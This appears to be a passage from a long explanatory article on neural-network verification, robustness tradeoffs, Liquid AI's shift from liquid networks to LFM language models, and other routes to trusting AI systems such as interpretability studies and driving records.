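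Lechner and the same co-authors then studied systems that are themselves random, such as a robot pushed by gusts of wind. Their 2022 paper on stability in stochastic control uses a neural network as a supermartingale, a score that is not expected to rise from one step to the next. If the score can't go below zero, starts at 10 and is expected to fall by at least 0.5 at every step outside a target region, the system will reach that region with probability 1, in at most 20 steps on average. Unlike the invariant for the Bayesian controller, this certificate allows for unlucky steps.

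### The proofs that do cover liquid networks

None of this work concerns liquid networks, whose equations are smooth, so a solver cannot divide their behaviour into a few linear cases as it can with ReLUs. Lechner also co-authored three papers, led by Sophie Gruenbacher of TU Wien, that take a different approach to continuous-time networks.

The approach is to construct a reachtube, a series of regions that together contain every state the system could reach from a given set of starting states. If the tube avoids all unsafe states, the system is safe for the period the tube covers. In *Lagrangian Reachtubes*, Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues (2020) start with a ball of possible states and calculate how far the system's equations could stretch it. For example, a starting radius of 0.01 and a stretching factor of 50 give a new radius of 0.5. Any overestimate at one step enlarges the next,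 until the tube is too wide to be useful. They reduce this growth by calculating two enclosures, a ball and an ellipsoid, and keeping only the overlap.

Their tool was the only one of the four they compared that could handle neural networks defined by differential equations. For one test system, a pole balanced on a cart by an LTC network, they constructed a tube up to time 0.57. This is a proof about a liquid network, but it covers a very short time and a system that needs no camera, and therefore no convolutional head.

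The methods in the next two papers give up certainty to extend what can be verified. In *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees*, Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues (2020) sample starting states and search from each for the trajectory that strays furthest. Their tube contains all reachable states with a confidence the user chooses, such as 99%. This avoids the accumulating overestimates, but the number of samples could still become enormous. The upper limit on that number grows with (δ/r)^(2n), where δ is the radius of the starting ball, r is the radius each sample is sure to cover and n is the number of state variables. If δ is twice r, each extra variable quadruples the limit, and 19 neurons alone contribute a factor of about 275 billion. Real cases may need far fewer samples than this worst case.

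The third method, GoTube (2022), estimates statistically how fast nearby trajectories can separate, whereas the 2020 method calculated a strict bound. GoTube can therefore handle larger systems, but its statistical guarantee is weaker than the proofs in Lechner's thesis. *TubeDAgger* (2025), which uses GoTube to mark out the states that a trained controller normally visits, describes it as suitable for black-box systems, including neural controllers.

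### Training for robustness made worse robots

A network must be robust before a verifier can prove that it is, and the standard way to make it robust is adversarial training. The training program alters each example, within a set limit, to cause the largest possible error, then adjusts the network to reduce that error. This usually lowers accuracy. Ordinary training easily exceeds 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, but a prize-winning method that Lechner cites reached only 89%, which means nearly three times as many mistakes.

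Lechner, Hasani, Grosu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, asked whether the trade-off in adversarial training is worthwhile for a robot. A robot makes several decisions a second, so accuracy on individual images doesn't settle the question. A car can recover from missing another vehicle in one frame, but if it never detects green vehicles, it will eventually hit one. The researchers therefore distinguished brief errors from those that are systematic or occur only under certain conditions.

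The thesis combines this study with a 2022 follow-up and covers three tasks: recognizing hand gestures from camera images, following a person with a laser scanner, and driving a car. For each task, Lechner and his colleagues trained networks normally and with increasing amounts of adversarial alteration. They also extended the method so that a developer can forbid certain decisions for whole sets of inputs, and interval arithmetic guarantees that the network never makes them. For driving, they counted crashes in four sets of 100 simulated runs, which used data collected in summer, in autumn, in winter and at night.

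The normally trained networks controlled the robots best. Those trained with very small alterations still behaved acceptably, but performance fell sharply when the alterations were large enough to matter. The follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini, Rus and colleagues, 2022), reports that newer training methods improved the tradeoff slightly, but the loss of accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by a factor of about ten. The researchers had to estimate the robustness of the larger networks by attacking them, because proof methods could not handle networks of that size. A stronger attack might have found further weaknesses, which would make the tradeoff look worse.

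### Lechner's 2022 outlook and the verifiers since

Lechner ended the thesis by predicting that verification would remain research "without much practical significance" unless it scales better and networks can be both accurate and robust. Faster hardware would not be enough, because the networks that companies deploy are growing too.

Verification has scaled better than one might expect from this forecast. The tool α,β-CROWN won the 2025 and 2026 competitions. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Its results varied greatly between types of network.

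| Test networks in 2026 | Parameters | Cases | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

Some of the first ACAS Xu proofs took days, and the competition now allows under two minutes for each. The speedup comes partly from hardware and partly from better algorithms. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the winning team reported that one new technique had cut total running time by more than half on a control problem. Verifiers have also become easier to write. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, settled 3,108 cases, and its developers built it in two months with Claude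 Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

The table also shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to what can be proved. The winner did better on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, than on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The comparison is not quite fair, because the winning team had proposed the transformer and CIFAR-100 tests and had removed the easy cases from them. The VGG16 test also had only 18 cases, some of which changed a single pixel. But a transformer's attention mechanism is also harder to bound than a ReLU.

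Another tool, ACT, is listed as proving all 200 transformer cases, which may be a breakthrough or an error. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other tests. The winning team had removed the transformer cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly claimed a proof would probably have escaped a penalty. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that other programs can check.

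Formal proofs about language models are further out of reach. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates limits on the outputs of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, when its inputs change slightly. The method widens these limits by a safety factor. Sampling found no violations in 150 cases, which is a careful test of whether the factor is large enough, but not a formal proof. Current models are also much larger, with billions of parameters.

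Lechner's other condition, that a network be both accurate and robust, is still far from met. The 2026 competition included image classifiers trained with some of the best methods for provable robustness. The most accurate of them on CIFAR-10 classified 85% of images correctly, but the verifier could prove that it was both correct and robust on only 60% when each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, could change by up to 2. When the values could change by up to 8, the best proven figure was 35%. A robot builder who wanted such a guarantee would still have to accept a much less accurate network.

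Many of the competition's proofs cover only small changes to a particular input, such as an image or a sentence. In the tests closest to Lechner's certificates, entrants must prove or refute that a controller is safe in every state within given limits. The networks in the 2026 set of these tests, called cersyve, had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. The winner proved six of the 12 cases and refuted the other six. Compact controllers have an advantage in such proofs if they work from a few measured quantities. A controller that steers by camera has thousands of inputs, and it is hard even to specify which images count as a road.

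## Small models compared with scale-driven deep learning

Researchers build compact controllers for one task at a time, and sometimes for one place, as with the private track in 2020. Developers of large models instead train one network on a huge, varied collection of text, images or recordings, then use it for many tasks without training it separately for each. This breadth also matters for safety, because a network trained on millions of different pictures is more likely to recognize a horse on the road than one trained on a few hours of lane keeping.

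### The universal law of robustness

There is also a theoretical argument for large networks. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network must be large to both fit its training data very closely and be smooth. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the output changes as the input changes. If the constant is low, a small change to an image cannot change the output much, which is close to how Lechner's thesis defines robustness.

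For n training examples of dimension d and a network with p parameters, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of

(ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

Here σ² is the noise in the training labels that can't be predicted from the input, and ε is how far the network's average squared error falls below that noise. The bound falls to about 1 when p reaches n × d, so a smooth fit needs roughly d parameters per training example, whereas one per example is normally enough to fit the data without requiring smoothness.

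The proof uses the fact that when the number of dimensions d is large, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere. The chance that one particular function with Lipschitz constant L matches n random labels is therefore tiny, about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent only about e^p noticeably different functions, so a match becomes likely only when p is at least about nd/L².

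For example, MNIST is a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Each picture has 784 pixels, but digits vary in far fewer ways, so we can assume an effective dimension of 100. Then n × d is 6 million. If the labels were random values of −1 and 1 and the network fitted them perfectly, ε/σ would be 1. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the law gives these values.

| Parameters | Lowest possible Lipschitz constant | Input change that moves the output from −1 to 1 at that slope |
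|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 600,000 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 6 million | 1 | 2 |

Bubeck and Sellke estimate the effective dimension of MNIST at between 15 and 150, which would require 1 to 10 million parameters. In an experiment they cite, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks trained for robustness on it had at most about a billion. They call these comparisons "highly speculative", but if the estimates are right, a steering system with 75,000 parameters looks much too small.

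The theorem has three conditions. The network's output must vary smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters can't be astronomically large. The labels must contain some noise. The inputs must come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that smooth functions of the inputs stay close to their average, as they do for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere.

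The requirement for n × d parameters depends heavily on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that condition and finds that this many parameters may not be necessary for data in general. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), one of the bounds for general data is on the order of n^(1/d). In the MNIST example, that value is about 1.1 regardless of the number of parameters in the network, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

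Compact controllers may also be exempt from the law because it applies only to networks whose training error is below the noise level. A human driver's steering is noisy, so a small network that learns the general pattern without reproducing every small movement is outside the theorem. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early can avoid their conclusion for the same reason. Distillation, in which a small network learns from a large one, does not avoid it.

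Large models are also not necessarily robust. Bubeck and Sellke describe a smooth function with n(d + 1) parameters that places a small bump at each training example, so a robust fit of that size exists for suitable data. But training may find a different function that fits equally well and is not robust.

### Why the drone researchers chose small networks

In their 2023 drone paper, Chahine and colleagues cite the law as a way to obtain robust controllers and say it agrees with the success of large models in language, image generation and control from camera images. They concede more to scale than the theorem proves, since the theorem shows only that size is necessary under its conditions, not that it is sufficient.

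Yet they kept to small networks because large ones take more computation, a reason unrelated to trust. A cheap chip that could run a large model on a drone would remove that objection, but not the objection that nobody can audit the model. Small networks can be the right engineering choice for a drone even if they are no easier to trust.

### From liquid neurons to language models

When Lechner, Hasani, Rus and Alexander Amini founded Liquid AI, trust was part of the pitch. In remarks to TechCrunch that MIT News reproduced, Hasani called the accountability and safety of large models "of paramount importance" and promised more "explainable" models. In *Liquid Foundation Models*, which announced the first LFMs, the company promised "significant control" and traced the models' design to dynamical systems theory.

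The second generation, LFM2, has little in common with the steering network. Lechner writes in *Flipping the Script* that his team "started from a strong Llama3-style transformer baseline" and changed it step by step. Transformers, the design behind most language models, use attention layers to compare each token (a word or piece of a word) with the tokens before it. LFM2 keeps some of these layers and adds short convolutions, which combine each token with the ones just before it. Lechner stresses that LFM2 has no recurrent layers of any kind.

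A short convolution keeps only the last few values and no running state, as Sebastian Raschka explains. In LFM2 it spans three tokens, so a token stops directly affecting that layer's output after two more tokens. A liquid neuron's state instead decays gradually. With a time constant of one second and no input, it still has 0.7% of its original value after five seconds. In LFM2, gates computed from the input scale the signal before and after each convolution, so a token's effect still depends on the input.

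The LFM3 text model, which Liquid AI released in October 2026, has 1.7 billion parameters in 24 layers. Thirteen layers are convolutions, which now span seven tokens. Five use sliding-window attention over 256 tokens, and six use global attention over the whole text, up to 256,000 tokens. The convolutions alone could draw on information from at most 78 tokens back, so the model depends on attention for anything earlier.

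In *Intelligence on the Edge*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Hasani said the design changed because liquid networks are hard to run in parallel. If each step of a recurrent network turns its state x into 0.5x + 1, two steps turn x into 0.25x + 1.5. This has the same form, so a computer can combine steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, getting through 8,192 steps in 13 rounds. In a liquid network, the state also affects its own rate of change nonlinearly, so two steps don't reduce to one simple step and the computer has to take them in order. The closed-form CfC network removes the solver but still has this problem. Hasani thought it might reach one to ten million neurons, still without running efficiently in parallel.

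He also argues that "scaling laws define architecture". He thinks built-in structure such as recurrence helps small models for particular tasks, but the larger a model is, the less structure it should have. Liquid AI therefore built an automatic search that tried 50 to 100 kinds of component on real devices. On ordinary processors, the search selected gated convolutions for 70–80% of the network and attention for most of the rest. Hasani says this removed human bias from the design, although Lechner says the work on LFM2 began with a transformer.

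The search optimized memory use, speed and performance on about 100 tests. Neither Hasani nor Lechner lists ease of auditing among the criteria, so there is no reason to expect the result to be easier to audit than other language models. Going through every parameter at one second each would take 21 hours for the 2020 steering system and 54 years for LFM3.

The other original claims do not carry over either. The proof that an LTC neuron's state stays within limits depends on its differential equation, which LFM3 does not use. The drone and driving tests did not include any LFM. Lechner's doctoral work showed that a network can lose its robustness when its numbers are rounded, as they are in the 4-bit version of LFM3 that Liquid AI advertises as fitting in about 1 GB. Liquid AI has kept the interest in small, efficient models and the idea that a network's behaviour over time should depend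 on its input. Hasani still recommends the original liquid networks where data are scarce, responses must come within microseconds, or the task is to simulate a physical process.

### Is "liquid" still the right word?

Outsiders describe the models differently. Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, call LFM2 "liquid-inspired" and list it with the LTC and CfC networks. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* calls one of the LFM2.5 models a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network, which fits Lechner's description better. McKinsey's *The case for liquid foundation models* introduces an interview with Hasani by saying that the company does not design transformer models. That is true only in a narrow sense, since 11 of LFM3's 24 layers use attention.

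Hasani cites gates as evidence that LFMs continue the earlier work. He says the liquid idea is to make a layer's behaviour depend on its input, and that his group applied it to state-space models, a family of linear recurrent networks, about a year and a half before the better-known Mamba did. But the LSTM, which dates from 1997, already had gates that depend on the input. Razzaq and colleagues note that its forget gate acts like an adjustable time constant. Gates therefore do link LFMs to the earlier work, but they don't distinguish LFMs from other networks.

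The CfC formula only approximates the solution to the liquid equation, although Hasani said in the podcast that his group had solved it in closed form. Razzaq and colleagues credit Cantini and others with an exact formulation that a recursive algorithm can compute to any precision.

Most criticism relevant to Lechner's position addresses general ideas rather than him. Lipton and Rudin wrote about interpretability in machine learning as a whole. In *Rethinking SWA*, Zhang (2025) objects to short convolutions, which several laboratories use, and argues that sliding-window attention suits current hardware better. Liquid AI has since replaced some of the convolutions in LFM3 with sliding-window attention because that gave the best balance of quality and speed, but it kept convolutions in more than half the layers.

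### What Lechner argues as a company officer

In *Flipping the Script*, Lechner says LFM2 was meant to perform well as a language model and run efficiently on small devices. His team measured speed on a Samsung phone. Removing the convolutions clearly lowered some test scores, while adding more attention slowed the model without meaningful improvement. Lechner does not mention interpretability. When he asks how much simpler models could become, he means using fewer kinds of component, which is not the same as making a trained model readable.

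His other public remarks are about cost and speed. SiliconANGLE's *Liquid AI debuts extremely small, high-performance foundation models for on device* (2025) quotes him as promising the performance of large models on specialized tasks "at zero marginal inference cost". The customer's device runs the model, so the software company pays nothing extra for each answer. A company post copied on the site backlist advertises a talk by Lechner on what limits the speed of language models. According to the post, the bottleneck is moving the weights rather than computing with them. A model normally needs all its weights for each token, so a phone that can read 50 GB from memory per second can produce at most about 50 tokens a second with a 1 GB model. This speed is a good reason to prefer small models, but it is unrelated to auditing.

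Speed and auditing can even require different designs. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) describes a model with 24 billion parameters that uses 2 billion of them for each token. That makes it fast, but an auditor would have to consider all 24 billion, since different tokens use different parameters.

Hasani and Liquid AI make the privacy argument more than Lechner does. A model that runs on a phone can keep the user's data there, which is a reason to trust the device with private information but not to trust the model's answers. Lechner may still hold his earlier views on auditing. His Liquid AI profile describes "robust and trustworthy machine learning" as the subject of his research at MIT, separately from his work for the company.

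### Small models can fail in their own ways

Liquid AI has published evidence that small size does not make a model reliable. Its *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) reports, citing earlier research, that small reasoning models are more prone to repeating the same passage until they run out of space, especially on hard problems that need long chains of reasoning. In the company's test, an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B looped in 10.2% of its answers to hard mathematics and programming questions.

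A loop often starts when the model is uncertain and produces a common word such as "So" or "Wait". Each repetition then makes the next more likely. To break the pattern, the researchers collected looping answers, found the token that began each first repeat, and trained the model to prefer other tokens at that point. The looping rate fell to 1.4%. They found and fixed the fault by studying the model's output, as the developer of a large black-box model would, rather than by examining its internal components.

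VentureBeat reports that many open models of this size also fail because they follow instructions unreliably, and that LFM2's training was designed to correct this. In *Everything I Learned Training Frontier Small Models*, Labonne (2026), Liquid AI's head of pre-training, also treats suppressing loops as part of building small models.

Careful training can make a small model more reliable than a larger one in some respects. LFM3's published results include a test of factual knowledge in which a model may decline to answer. The outcomes below are per 100 questions, converted from the published percentages.

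| Model | Parameters | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3 | 1.7 billion | 7 | 7 | 86 |
| LFM2.5 | 2.6 billion | 9 | 42 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5, from Alibaba | 9.7 billion | 13 | 41 | 46 |

LFM3 gave the fewest right answers but was far less likely to give a wrong one. Size alone cannot explain this, since LFM2.5 is also small and gave wrong answers about six times as often. The new training is the more likely cause, although the architecture also changed. LFM3 declined to answer 86 questions in 100, which makes it of little use as a source of facts. Liquid AI acknowledges that larger models still do better on knowledge and on long programming tasks. Hasani told McKinsey that he expects a "hybrid future" in which large models work on the hardest problems and small ones run on devices.

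### Other ways to earn trust

If large models remain necessary for some work, people need ways to check them as they are, such as tracing how a model reaches a particular answer. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced part of the model with a network of more readable units, called features, and mapped how the features affected one another. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

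This is stronger evidence than the activity plots of the worm circuits, because the researchers intervened and checked the effect. But the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It does not explain why the model attends to some words and not others, and the readable network only approximates the original. A person needs hours to follow the result even for a short prompt, so nobody could check every decision of a robot this way.

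A second approach is to train a language model that is easier to read from the start. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing almost all of a model's connections to zero. In one test, the model had to close quoted text in a computer program with the right kind of quotation mark. The researchers isolated the circuit, a handful of connected parts, that performed this task and confirmed that the model failed without it. Across their simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

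This supports Lechner's view that sparse wiring makes networks easier to understand, and applies it to language. It also suggests that the number of connections involved in a decision matters more than the total size of the model. However, Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and they had not found a way to scale them beyond tens of millions of active connections while keeping them readable. LFM3 has 1.7 billion parameters and has to run efficiently on a phone, so the method in its present form would not suit it.

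The third approach is to judge a system by its operating record, without looking inside. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the driverless-car company Waymo (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. An operating record covers the whole car, including its sensors, maps and backup systems, while an audit of 19 neurons covers only one part. It also measures how often people are hurt, which matters most to passengers and pedestrians, although Waymo was studying its own cars.

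Measuring the rate of very rare failures takes much longer driving records. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND calculated in 2016 that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of American drivers. That rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover the distance. If the developer changes the software or sends the cars to a city with different weather, part of the old record may no longer apply.

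By this standard, liquid networks have a very short record. The NCP reached its target in all 40 of its flights in the training wood. But even if the flights were independent, a network that fails 7% of the time would have about a one in 20 chance of doing the same.
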